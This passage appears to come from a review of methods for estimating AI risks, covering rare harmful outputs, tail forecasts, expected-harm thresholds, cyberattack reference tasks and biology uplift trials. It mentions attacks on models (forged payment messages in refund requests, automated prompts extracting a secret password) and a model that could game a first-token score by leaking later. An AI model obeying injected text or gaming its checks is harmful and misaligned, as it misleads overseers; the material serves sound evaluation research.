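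*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on small models, reports that the search for inputs often found nothing for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. The paper proposes a method that works on the activations and approaches the rare event in stages, multiplying the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before, much as the milestone method does for long tasks.

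Which activation method was better depended on whether underestimates were worse than overestimates. If the two were equally bad, the new method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. If underestimates were much worse, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator arguing that a model is safe therefore has reason to prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

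Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. For a fixed query, they sample k answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and have a judge (another AI model) mark each one as harmful or not. Each harmful answer then receives a weight:

weight = (probability that the original model writes this answer) / (probability that the altered model writes it)

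The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by k. Suppose the altered model gives 1,000 answers, of which 500 are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each harmful one. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. If the evaluators had sampled 1,000 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

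The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can write every answer the original can. In practice, the altered model also has to fail in similar ways. If the original model's rare harmful answers are calm and technical while the altered model mostly writes rants, a sample may contain none of those calm answers, and the estimate will then be far too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the altered model close to the original, for example by mixing the two models' predictions for each word.

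Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas only about one in 20 sets of that size would contain a harmful answer to count. The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates, some as low as five in a trillion, because the brute-force figures came from only 10,000 answers per query. Even ten harmful answers among 10,000 leave a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

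The brute-force samples also showed that testing one answer per question can miss most of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions, with no jailbreaks, to five openly available models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one answer to each and always picked the most likely next token. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so models that look equally safe on one answer per question can differ after many.

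The judge's errors may account for some of the increase. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of questions that only ever get harmless answers would have at least one answer marked harmful after 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors affect their estimates.

Small changes in wording also made a large difference. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. An evaluator who measured p precisely for one wording would have learned little about how the model responds to the question in general.

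For this reason, the researchers also forecast the risk from queries outside the test. They used 30% of the rewritten questions to predict how likely the worst of the remaining 70% was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were close. This was easier than forecasting for a real deployment. They split the rewritten questions at random, so almost every original question would have had versions in both parts, and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

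In this form, the method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues did not test it on models that reason before they answer or on conversations of several turns. Importance sampling also has to produce the failures it measures. This is acceptable when the failure is text that nobody outside the laboratory will read, but testing an agent that deletes databases would require a very secure sandbox.

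### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Better measurements of p do not help if the test omits the inputs that would cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model for which about one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make it comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

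Extrapolation can still work here if the dangerous prompts are extreme versions of prompts in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail must be log-linear, meaning that log S continues in a straight line up to the deployment size. The test must also contain the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores in deployment. A random sample from real use can violate the second assumption if it is too small.

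Suppose one refund request in 50,000 contains a forged message from the shop's payment system, and the agent pays half of these requests. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including none of them. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary requests, and the forecast for 100,000 requests would still be 1.7%. But about two of the 100,000 requests in deployment would contain forged messages, each with a p of 50%.

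Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts, one of which is noise from the few scores used to fit the line. With ten scores, this noise makes the forecast too high on average. The top score in a test of 1,000 is treated as a one-in-1,000 score, but it is usually rarer, so the line rises too quickly. This would help explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts were too low.

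If the tail curves, the forecast is too high when scores rise more slowly than the line and too low when they rise faster. Kinds of input that appear only in deployment also make the forecast too low. The noise differs between models only in scale, but the curvature and the effect of missing inputs depend on the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For 85,601 English prompts labelled as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, the largest about 120 times the size of the smallest. Forecasts from tests of 44 prompts were too low for each of the eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between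 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no consistent trend with model size.

These factors come from the deployment size where the forecast was furthest off for each model, so the usual error was smaller. The tests were also less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used, and an offensive first word is much milder than serious harm. Still, nobody had designed these prompts to make the forecast fail.

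Forecasts from larger tests were sometimes too high. On a similar measure for the smallest Qwen3 model, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores level off at a ceiling while the line keeps rising, but their checks could not confirm this. Developers don't know in advance whether a forecast will be too high or too low, so they cannot rely on a fixed safety margin.

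### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, fitting a better curve will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs, including the rare kinds, at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

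A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

The method was tested on a game in which a small language model has a secret password in its instructions and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks from an automated search. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57 before training and less than two afterward. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the original forecasts with a formula,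 reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

The results were less decisive in a second setting, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. It did better only when the researchers also applied a correction formula. The error then fell by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training with the same kind of correction.

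In the password game, training also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, leaving it so small that the forecast's accuracy hardly matters. A gentler version of the training kept the risk scores near their original values, which makes it more useful to a developer who wants to assess a model roughly as it is. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. In one of these sets, a forecast that had been about 60 times too low came within a factor of two.

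The first attempts on the toxic prompts reduced error much more, but the models had stopped working. When the researchers asked some of them ordinary questions, most of the replies consisted of asterisks. A penalty meant to keep the models close to their original behaviour had acted at the wrong point in the reply. Judged only by forecast error and risk scores, these runs looked very successful, but Schwarzer and Niekum do not count them as evidence for their method.

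A model can also learn to score well without becoming safer. The password score depended only on the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none. They recommend checks like this, using measurements that played no part in training.

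The largest model trained in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores covered a single token, so nobody knows whether the method works for long answers or for agents built on the largest models. The method also doesn't help a regulator who has to assess a finished model without retraining it. Developers who retrain a model would have to repeat at least some of their other safety tests, because the earlier results describe a different model.

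The training also requires examples of the rare inputs that a small test is likely to miss. Schwarzer and Niekum's new test sets contained only the kinds of inputs that the model had trained on. To include a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million, a developer would need hundreds of millions of prompts or would already have to know what it looks like.

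## Deriving the threshold from expected harm

A forecast of a model's worst failures does not include how much harm each failure would do. The online shop may learn that its worst refund request would trigger a false payment about once in 60 attempts, but it cannot judge how serious that is without knowing how many people will try and how much each could take. Capability levels also leave out the amount of harm. A model that can take over a simulated company network in six runs out of ten adds little harm if only a few vetted security engineers can use it, but could be very harmful if anyone can download it.

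Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that developers start with a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A threshold might require that an AI system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The developer then works back to the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. This would address Ziosi and colleagues' complaint that capability thresholds serve as a proxy for both likelihood and severity.

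A limit on harm uses the same units for different dangers, so a developer can see whether it is tolerating far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A company that sets the limit before testing also cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that is, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

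The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from. A company with a fixed limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. The limit itself is hard to choose too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on industry and country. They conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and that companies should still rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

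### From a limit on harm to a test score

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to connect a test score to an amount of harm. Evaluators first choose a few scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues' lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are plausible, have happened before or give AI an obvious role. They accept that this favours familiar attacks over new ones.

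For each scenario, the evaluators estimate four quantities and multiply them:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI and once for a world in which attackers have the model, and the difference is the added harm. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack ten hospitals a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $5 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model draws in 50 more groups, lets each group make 16 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm triples to $600 million, although none of the four quantities has doubled.

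Past incidents help with the estimates for a world without AI. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues show experts about five test tasks of increasing difficulty and ask, for each task, what attackers could achieve with a model that can do that task but none of the harder ones. If the experts' answers imply $250 million of added harm for a model that can do the third task and $400 million for one that can do the fourth, a limit of $300 million puts the capability threshold between those two tasks. The limit for each scenario has to be only a share of the limit for all cyberattacks, because otherwise the total harm could exceed the overall limit even if every scenario stayed within its own.

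In this method, a model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. That standard is too strict when attackers can retry. A model that solves task 4 in a third of its attempts would be rated as able to do only task 3.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, each a different kind of cyberattack. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also use language models to simulate experts. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI systems of the time increased the expected harm.

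The experts disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the test task got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models. The simulated experts also predicted less total risk than the human experts, and this gap widened on harder tasks, so a developer that relied on the simulated experts could set a higher threshold. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

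### Required steps and alternative steps

Most attacks have several steps, and evaluators have to combine the probabilities of those steps. If an attack requires every step, evaluators multiply the probabilities, as they do for the milestones of a task. If any one step is enough, the chance of success is one minus the product of (1 − p) across the steps, the same formula as for the chance of at least one failure.

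Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network through a phishing email, which works 30% of the time, or through an unpatched flaw, which works 20% of the time. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. The attacker must then gain control of the network (50%) and lock the files (40%), so the whole attack succeeds 8.8% of the time.

The same help from AI matters more at a required step than at one with alternatives. If a model doubles the chance of locking the files, the chance that the whole attack succeeds also doubles, to 17.6%. If it doubles the chance that phishing succeeds instead, the whole attack's chance of success rises only to 13.6%, because the attacker already had another way in.

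The formula for alternatives assumes that they succeed or fail independently. A company that trains its staff well probably also patches its software, so an attacker who fails one way is more likely to fail the other way too, and 44% would be too high. It would also be too high if fear of discovery limited the attacker to one attempt. Other simplifications make the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues leave out a term for routes that nobody has modelled, and they do not let the number of attackers rise with the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

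### Developers' cyber thresholds

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues try to use expected harm to derive a minimum threshold that every developer could share. They begin with the wording of the developers' policies on cyberattacks.

OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind has one level, which a model reaches if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic once described a dangerous level of cyber ability in its policy but said the exact threshold was unclear. It dropped the category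 in the February 2026 version.

OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm results compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold if it automated attacks that good defences mostly stopped.

The difference had practical effects in April 2026, when OpenAI classified its new model GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the same month, did better on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anterola and colleagues think developers could agree on a common version of OpenAI's High level, but not yet of its Critical level, because the other two companies have no equivalent.

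### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Anterola and colleagues wanted a reference task that models had not yet mastered, that other researchers accepted and that resembled a real attack. They rejected Cybench, a set of security exercises, because models already scored about 93%. They chose a simulated attack in which an AI agent must complete 32 steps to take control of a corporate network. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run it on successive models, though nobody has independently replicated the results.

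A model would cross the proposed threshold if it completed the whole attack at all, with every model limited to 100 million tokens per run and using the same agent software. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues intend this as the lowest of several thresholds, with others for finding software flaws and for attacking well-defended targets.

The last column of this table gives the highest true completion rate consistent with each result, calculated from the number of runs as a one-sided 95% bound.

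| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions | Highest rate left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 | 85% |

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. The requirement doesn't prevent this, because the lower end is above zero whenever the task is completed at least once. With one completion in ten runs, a 95% interval starts at about 0.25%, and even one completion in 1,000 runs would meet the requirement.

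Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends heavily on how many times evaluators run the test. A model that completes 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of crossing it in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance. This prevents a developer from stopping early, before the model crosses the threshold, but the developer could still plan only a few runs.

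A rule that guarded against luck would compare the lower bound with a rate above zero. If the bound had to exceed 5%, a model would need three completions in ten runs, so Mythos Preview would cross the threshold and GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues avoid setting a rate above zero because someone would have to justify it. They could justify their own rule more simply, since a single genuine completion proves that the model can carry out the attack.

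The risk of a late warning is larger than the paper suggests. It lists GPT-4o's completion rate as roughly zero and those of the other three models with no completions as below 5%, but ten failed runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Evaluators would need 59 runs without a completion to put the rate below 5% with 95% confidence. A model that completes one run in five has an 11% chance of failing all ten, and this rule would then give its developer no reason to add safeguards.

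Anterola and colleagues also argue that the first completions mark a real change in what models can do. The evidence for this is strong for Mythos Preview but weak for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were equally good at the attack, both completions in their 20 combined runs would have come from GPT-5.5 about 24% of the time. The average number of steps also rose gradually.

A steady improvement in reliability per step can look sudden when only a complete attack counts. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently at the same rate, a model would complete 3% of runs at 90% reliability per step, 19% at 95%, and 52% at 98%.

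### Why the computing budget is part of the threshold

An agent with more tokens can try more approaches, and catch and recover from more of its mistakes. Anterola and colleagues report that success on the simulated attack rises in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

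A model that never completes the attack with 100 million tokens might therefore complete it with a billion. If the threshold did not specify a token budget, a developer could stay below it by ending each run early, and two developers could report different results for equally capable models.

However, real attackers can use more than 100 million tokens. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but to argue that its model is too weak to cause harm, a developer would have to test it with the largest budget a realistic attacker could afford. That budget grows as computing becomes cheaper, so a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

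### From completed attacks to dollars

To estimate the harm, Anterola and colleagues start from a published figure of $500 billion for the annual cost of cybercrime worldwide without AI. They divide it among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to compromises on a national scale, and estimate how many more attacks a model would make possible:

added harm = (extra attempts as a share of existing ones) × (existing attempts) × (probability of success with AI) × (harm per success)

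For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 existing attempts a year, 10% more attempts with AI, and $4 million of harm per success. They set the probability of success at 0.60 because Mythos Preview completed the task in six of ten runs. The added harm is 0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

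Most of this total, $49.65 billion, comes from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware attacks on small businesses. The estimates for these do not depend on whether the model can complete the 32-step takeover of a corporate network. The total would be $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's two completions in ten runs, and $49.9 billion with none.

The estimate therefore cannot justify the proposed trigger. Anterola and colleagues compare the added harm with a limit of $1 billion a year, but by their own figures even a model that never completes the attack would exceed that limit fifty times over, so no score on this test separates acceptable from unacceptable harm. If the figures were right, a better reference task would measure how much a model helps with phishing and email fraud. Anterola and colleagues say the trigger rests on the change from no completions to some, not on the dollar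 calculation.

They also acknowledge that the figures are uncertain, giving the $500 billion a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, so the large share for phishing and fraud is an assumption. Multiplying the success rates for the separate steps of a corporate attack, using the earlier expert estimates for ransomware, gives an overall success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulation. Anterola and colleagues do not explain this difference. Using 8.4% would reduce the estimated harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

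The calculation also leaves out help for defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. If better defence cancelled all the added harm from the simpler attacks, about $18 billion would remain. But the formula also misses some harm, because it counts only extra attempts and existing attackers can use AI too. If AI raised the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, as Anterola and colleagues assume for the new ones, it would add another $16 billion.

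### The same model under different release conditions

A strength of this approach is that it treats access as part of the risk. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from each kind of attack by an exposure factor, which they set to 1 for public access through an API (a service that lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers).

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
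|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | close to 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted customers depends on the attacker. Identity checks should keep out most petty criminals, but a state can set up a company that looks legitimate. To get expected harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

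This gives auditors something to measure, such as how often a false identity passes the checks or a stolen account goes unnoticed. Nobody has measured these things well enough to supply the factors, which Anterola and colleagues describe as their own uncited assumptions. If the factor for criminals who attack large companies were 10% instead of 0.9%, those attacks alone would add $1.8 billion a year, and access for vetted customers would no longer meet the limit. Only the conclusion about unrestricted public access holds across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime.

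### An average that hides the tail

A 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster has the same expected cost as 100,000 thefts a year of $10,000 each. Both come to $1 billion a year, but a society can absorb the thefts far more easily. If a few events cause most of the harm, the expected value also depends almost entirely on estimates of how often those events happen, and those estimates have the least evidence behind them.

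The $1 billion limit makes this problem worse. It comes from California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that covers single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage or that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anterola and colleagues compare it with an annual total, most of which comes from incidents that each cost less than $1 million. They acknowledge the mismatch and say the figure is only a rough reference point.

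The paper's numbers give a very different answer for single incidents. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cause more than $1 billion of harm per success, and multiplying out the assumptions for these two gives 0.0026 extra incidents a year, or about one every 380 years. Under public access, the model's expected harm is 68 times the limit if the limit applies to the annual total, but the model would hardly ever cause an incident of the kind the law describes.

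That reassuring figure depends on the assumption that new attackers using AI would succeed at these large attacks only once or twice in 1,000 attempts. If they succeeded 10% of the time, as existing attackers do in the same model, there would be an extra billion-dollar incident about every seven years. Such incidents would be more than 50 times as frequent, but expected annual harm would rise by less than 1%, so a regulator who looked only at the average would barely notice the change.

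Defenders of the method can reply that the same model can give a high percentile of harm as well as the average. Murray and colleagues run thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, so they can state, for example, the chance that annual damage exceeds a given amount.

Their percentiles do not answer the objection, because the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average harm per attack, not how much harm varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates the total risk when a few events are extremely costly, and they recommend modelling such events separately. They also mention a fuller simulation that would sample both the uncertain averages and the individual outcomes, but they do not use it. Anterola and colleagues did not run simulations, so their figures have no percentiles.

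Even with a full simulation, the percentile must be high enough to include a rare disaster. If the only possible harm is a $100 billion loss with a 1% chance of happening each year, the 95th percentile of annual harm is zero and the 99.5th is $100 billion.

Regulators in other industries often set a different limit for each size of accident instead of relying on one number. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, where the highest accepted probability of an accident that kills ten people is one in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths the limit is one in ten million, and for 1,000 deaths it is one in a billion. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the accepted probability falls a hundredfold. Under such limits, a developer could not offset a higher chance of catastrophe with fewer small thefts, but it would have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe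 itself.

### Where the evidence does not support a number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons and concluded that they could not set a threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning, and no single test covers all six stages, leaves room for scores to improve, and is accepted by several developers.

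The closest evidence comes from trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' written laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

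Researchers can compare estimates of cybercrime with records of real losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare an estimate with. Anterola and colleagues therefore assign no values to the number of attacks or the harm from each. They suggest that a future threshold could be met when a high percentile of the estimated increase in success exceeds a set level, as long as the increase comes from the difficult practical stages.

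They focus on those stages because help with planning may change little while the laboratory work remains hard. Multiplying the chances of success at each required stage supports this only in part. If a model doubled the chance of success at an early stage, it would double the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however hard the later stages were. That chance might still be tiny, but doubling it can add a great deal of expected harm when an attack could kill millions of people.

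## Whether results on reference tasks carry over to deployment

An estimate of expected harm depends on how well a model's test score predicts what people could do with the model outside the test. The other methods also depend on this. A proxy task works only if a model that fails it would also fail the harmful task it represents, and a time horizon measured on programming exercises has to predict how the model will do on the programming a company needs. Defenders and critics of reference tasks disagree mainly about how well test results predict performance outside the test.

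Results on reference tasks can understate or overstate what a model can do in deployment. A test that understates ability undermines any argument that the model is unable to do something dangerous. Overstated results mislead companies deciding whether to hand a job over to the model, and in safety testing they may lead developers to add unnecessary safeguards.

### What a failed test can prove

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not the upper bound needed to argue that the model is unable to do something. A model may fail a test only because evaluators elicited its abilities poorly, and they have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything it can do.

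Even the lower bound applies only to a narrow range of tasks. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real attacks involve problems from outside that set. Failures on separate skills are also hard to interpret, because a model that is competent at some parts of an attack and narrowly fails at the others might learn the missing skills from material in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

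The usual reply is that evaluators can rule out misuse without finding a model's true limit, as long as they get more out of the model than any attacker would. They often have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but add that evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the weights, and that they can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state. They thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time missed important routes to harm or failed to bring out the models' full abilities.

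The reply is weaker when the concern is an AI system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator found. Fine-tuning cannot reveal all of these abilities, because it needs examples of the ability and nobody has examples of undiscovered kinds of attack.

Developers also rely on a safety margin: they test for an easier "precursor" ability and plan to act when a model shows it, before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability may follow the precursor before the next test. The two may even appear together if one improvement in training produces both.

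These objections show that failing a test does not prove a model is unable to do the task. But a safety case only has to show that the probability of harm is low enough, so the practical question is how far test results usually differ from results in real use, and in which direction.

### From virology questions to the laboratory bench

Biology has some of the best evidence that tests overstate what a model adds in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite a result that a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. When they gave the same test to people, novices with access to several AI models scored 27.7%, experts with only the internet 22.2%, and novices with only the internet 5.1%. Only ten novices answered the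 written questions, and the experts had at most 30 minutes for each one.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has similar results. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. The institute checked in a laboratory whether some AI-written protocols were feasible.

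In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of help lets novices do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

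Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On the virology test, AI multiplied the novices' score by about 5.4, well above that interval. The two studies used different people but many of the same models, so differences between the models probably explain little of the gap.

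AI may still have helped in the trial. The group with AI did better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data therefore fit anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

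So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues suggest reasons for the gap between test and laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

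*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the trial with the UK institute's protocol study and concludes that the protocol study measured writing, not production. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with an AI model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. Hong and colleagues found no such relation between AI use and success in growing cells.

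For now, the published trial is the stronger evidence, and it suggests that written tests overstate how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. It does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skills.

### Engineering without research judgement

In AI research, too, the choice of reference task can reverse the conclusion. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. An AI company has also reported that a paper by its system, with some human help on the manuscript, passed peer review at a leading conference.

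Peer review is an unreliable test, though. In each of two experiments, the AI conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for running experiments. The agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

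The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which the researchers had to do. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom the researchers surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

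The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring ideas but settled on a method after five. Both tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave up on them too early and presented weak negative results as findings. The agents could ask an AI reviewer for comments, but it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A benchmark with a fixed score would not expose these weaknesses, because its designers have already chosen the question and defined progress.

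Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI system's writing, and they may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

The rejections are good evidence that these agents could not replace a researcher, but much weaker evidence that they could not speed up AI research dangerously. That harm may not require full automation, as METR argued in objecting to Anthropic's threshold, and the agents in this study could already do the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a fixed score.

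### The same model in another kind of work

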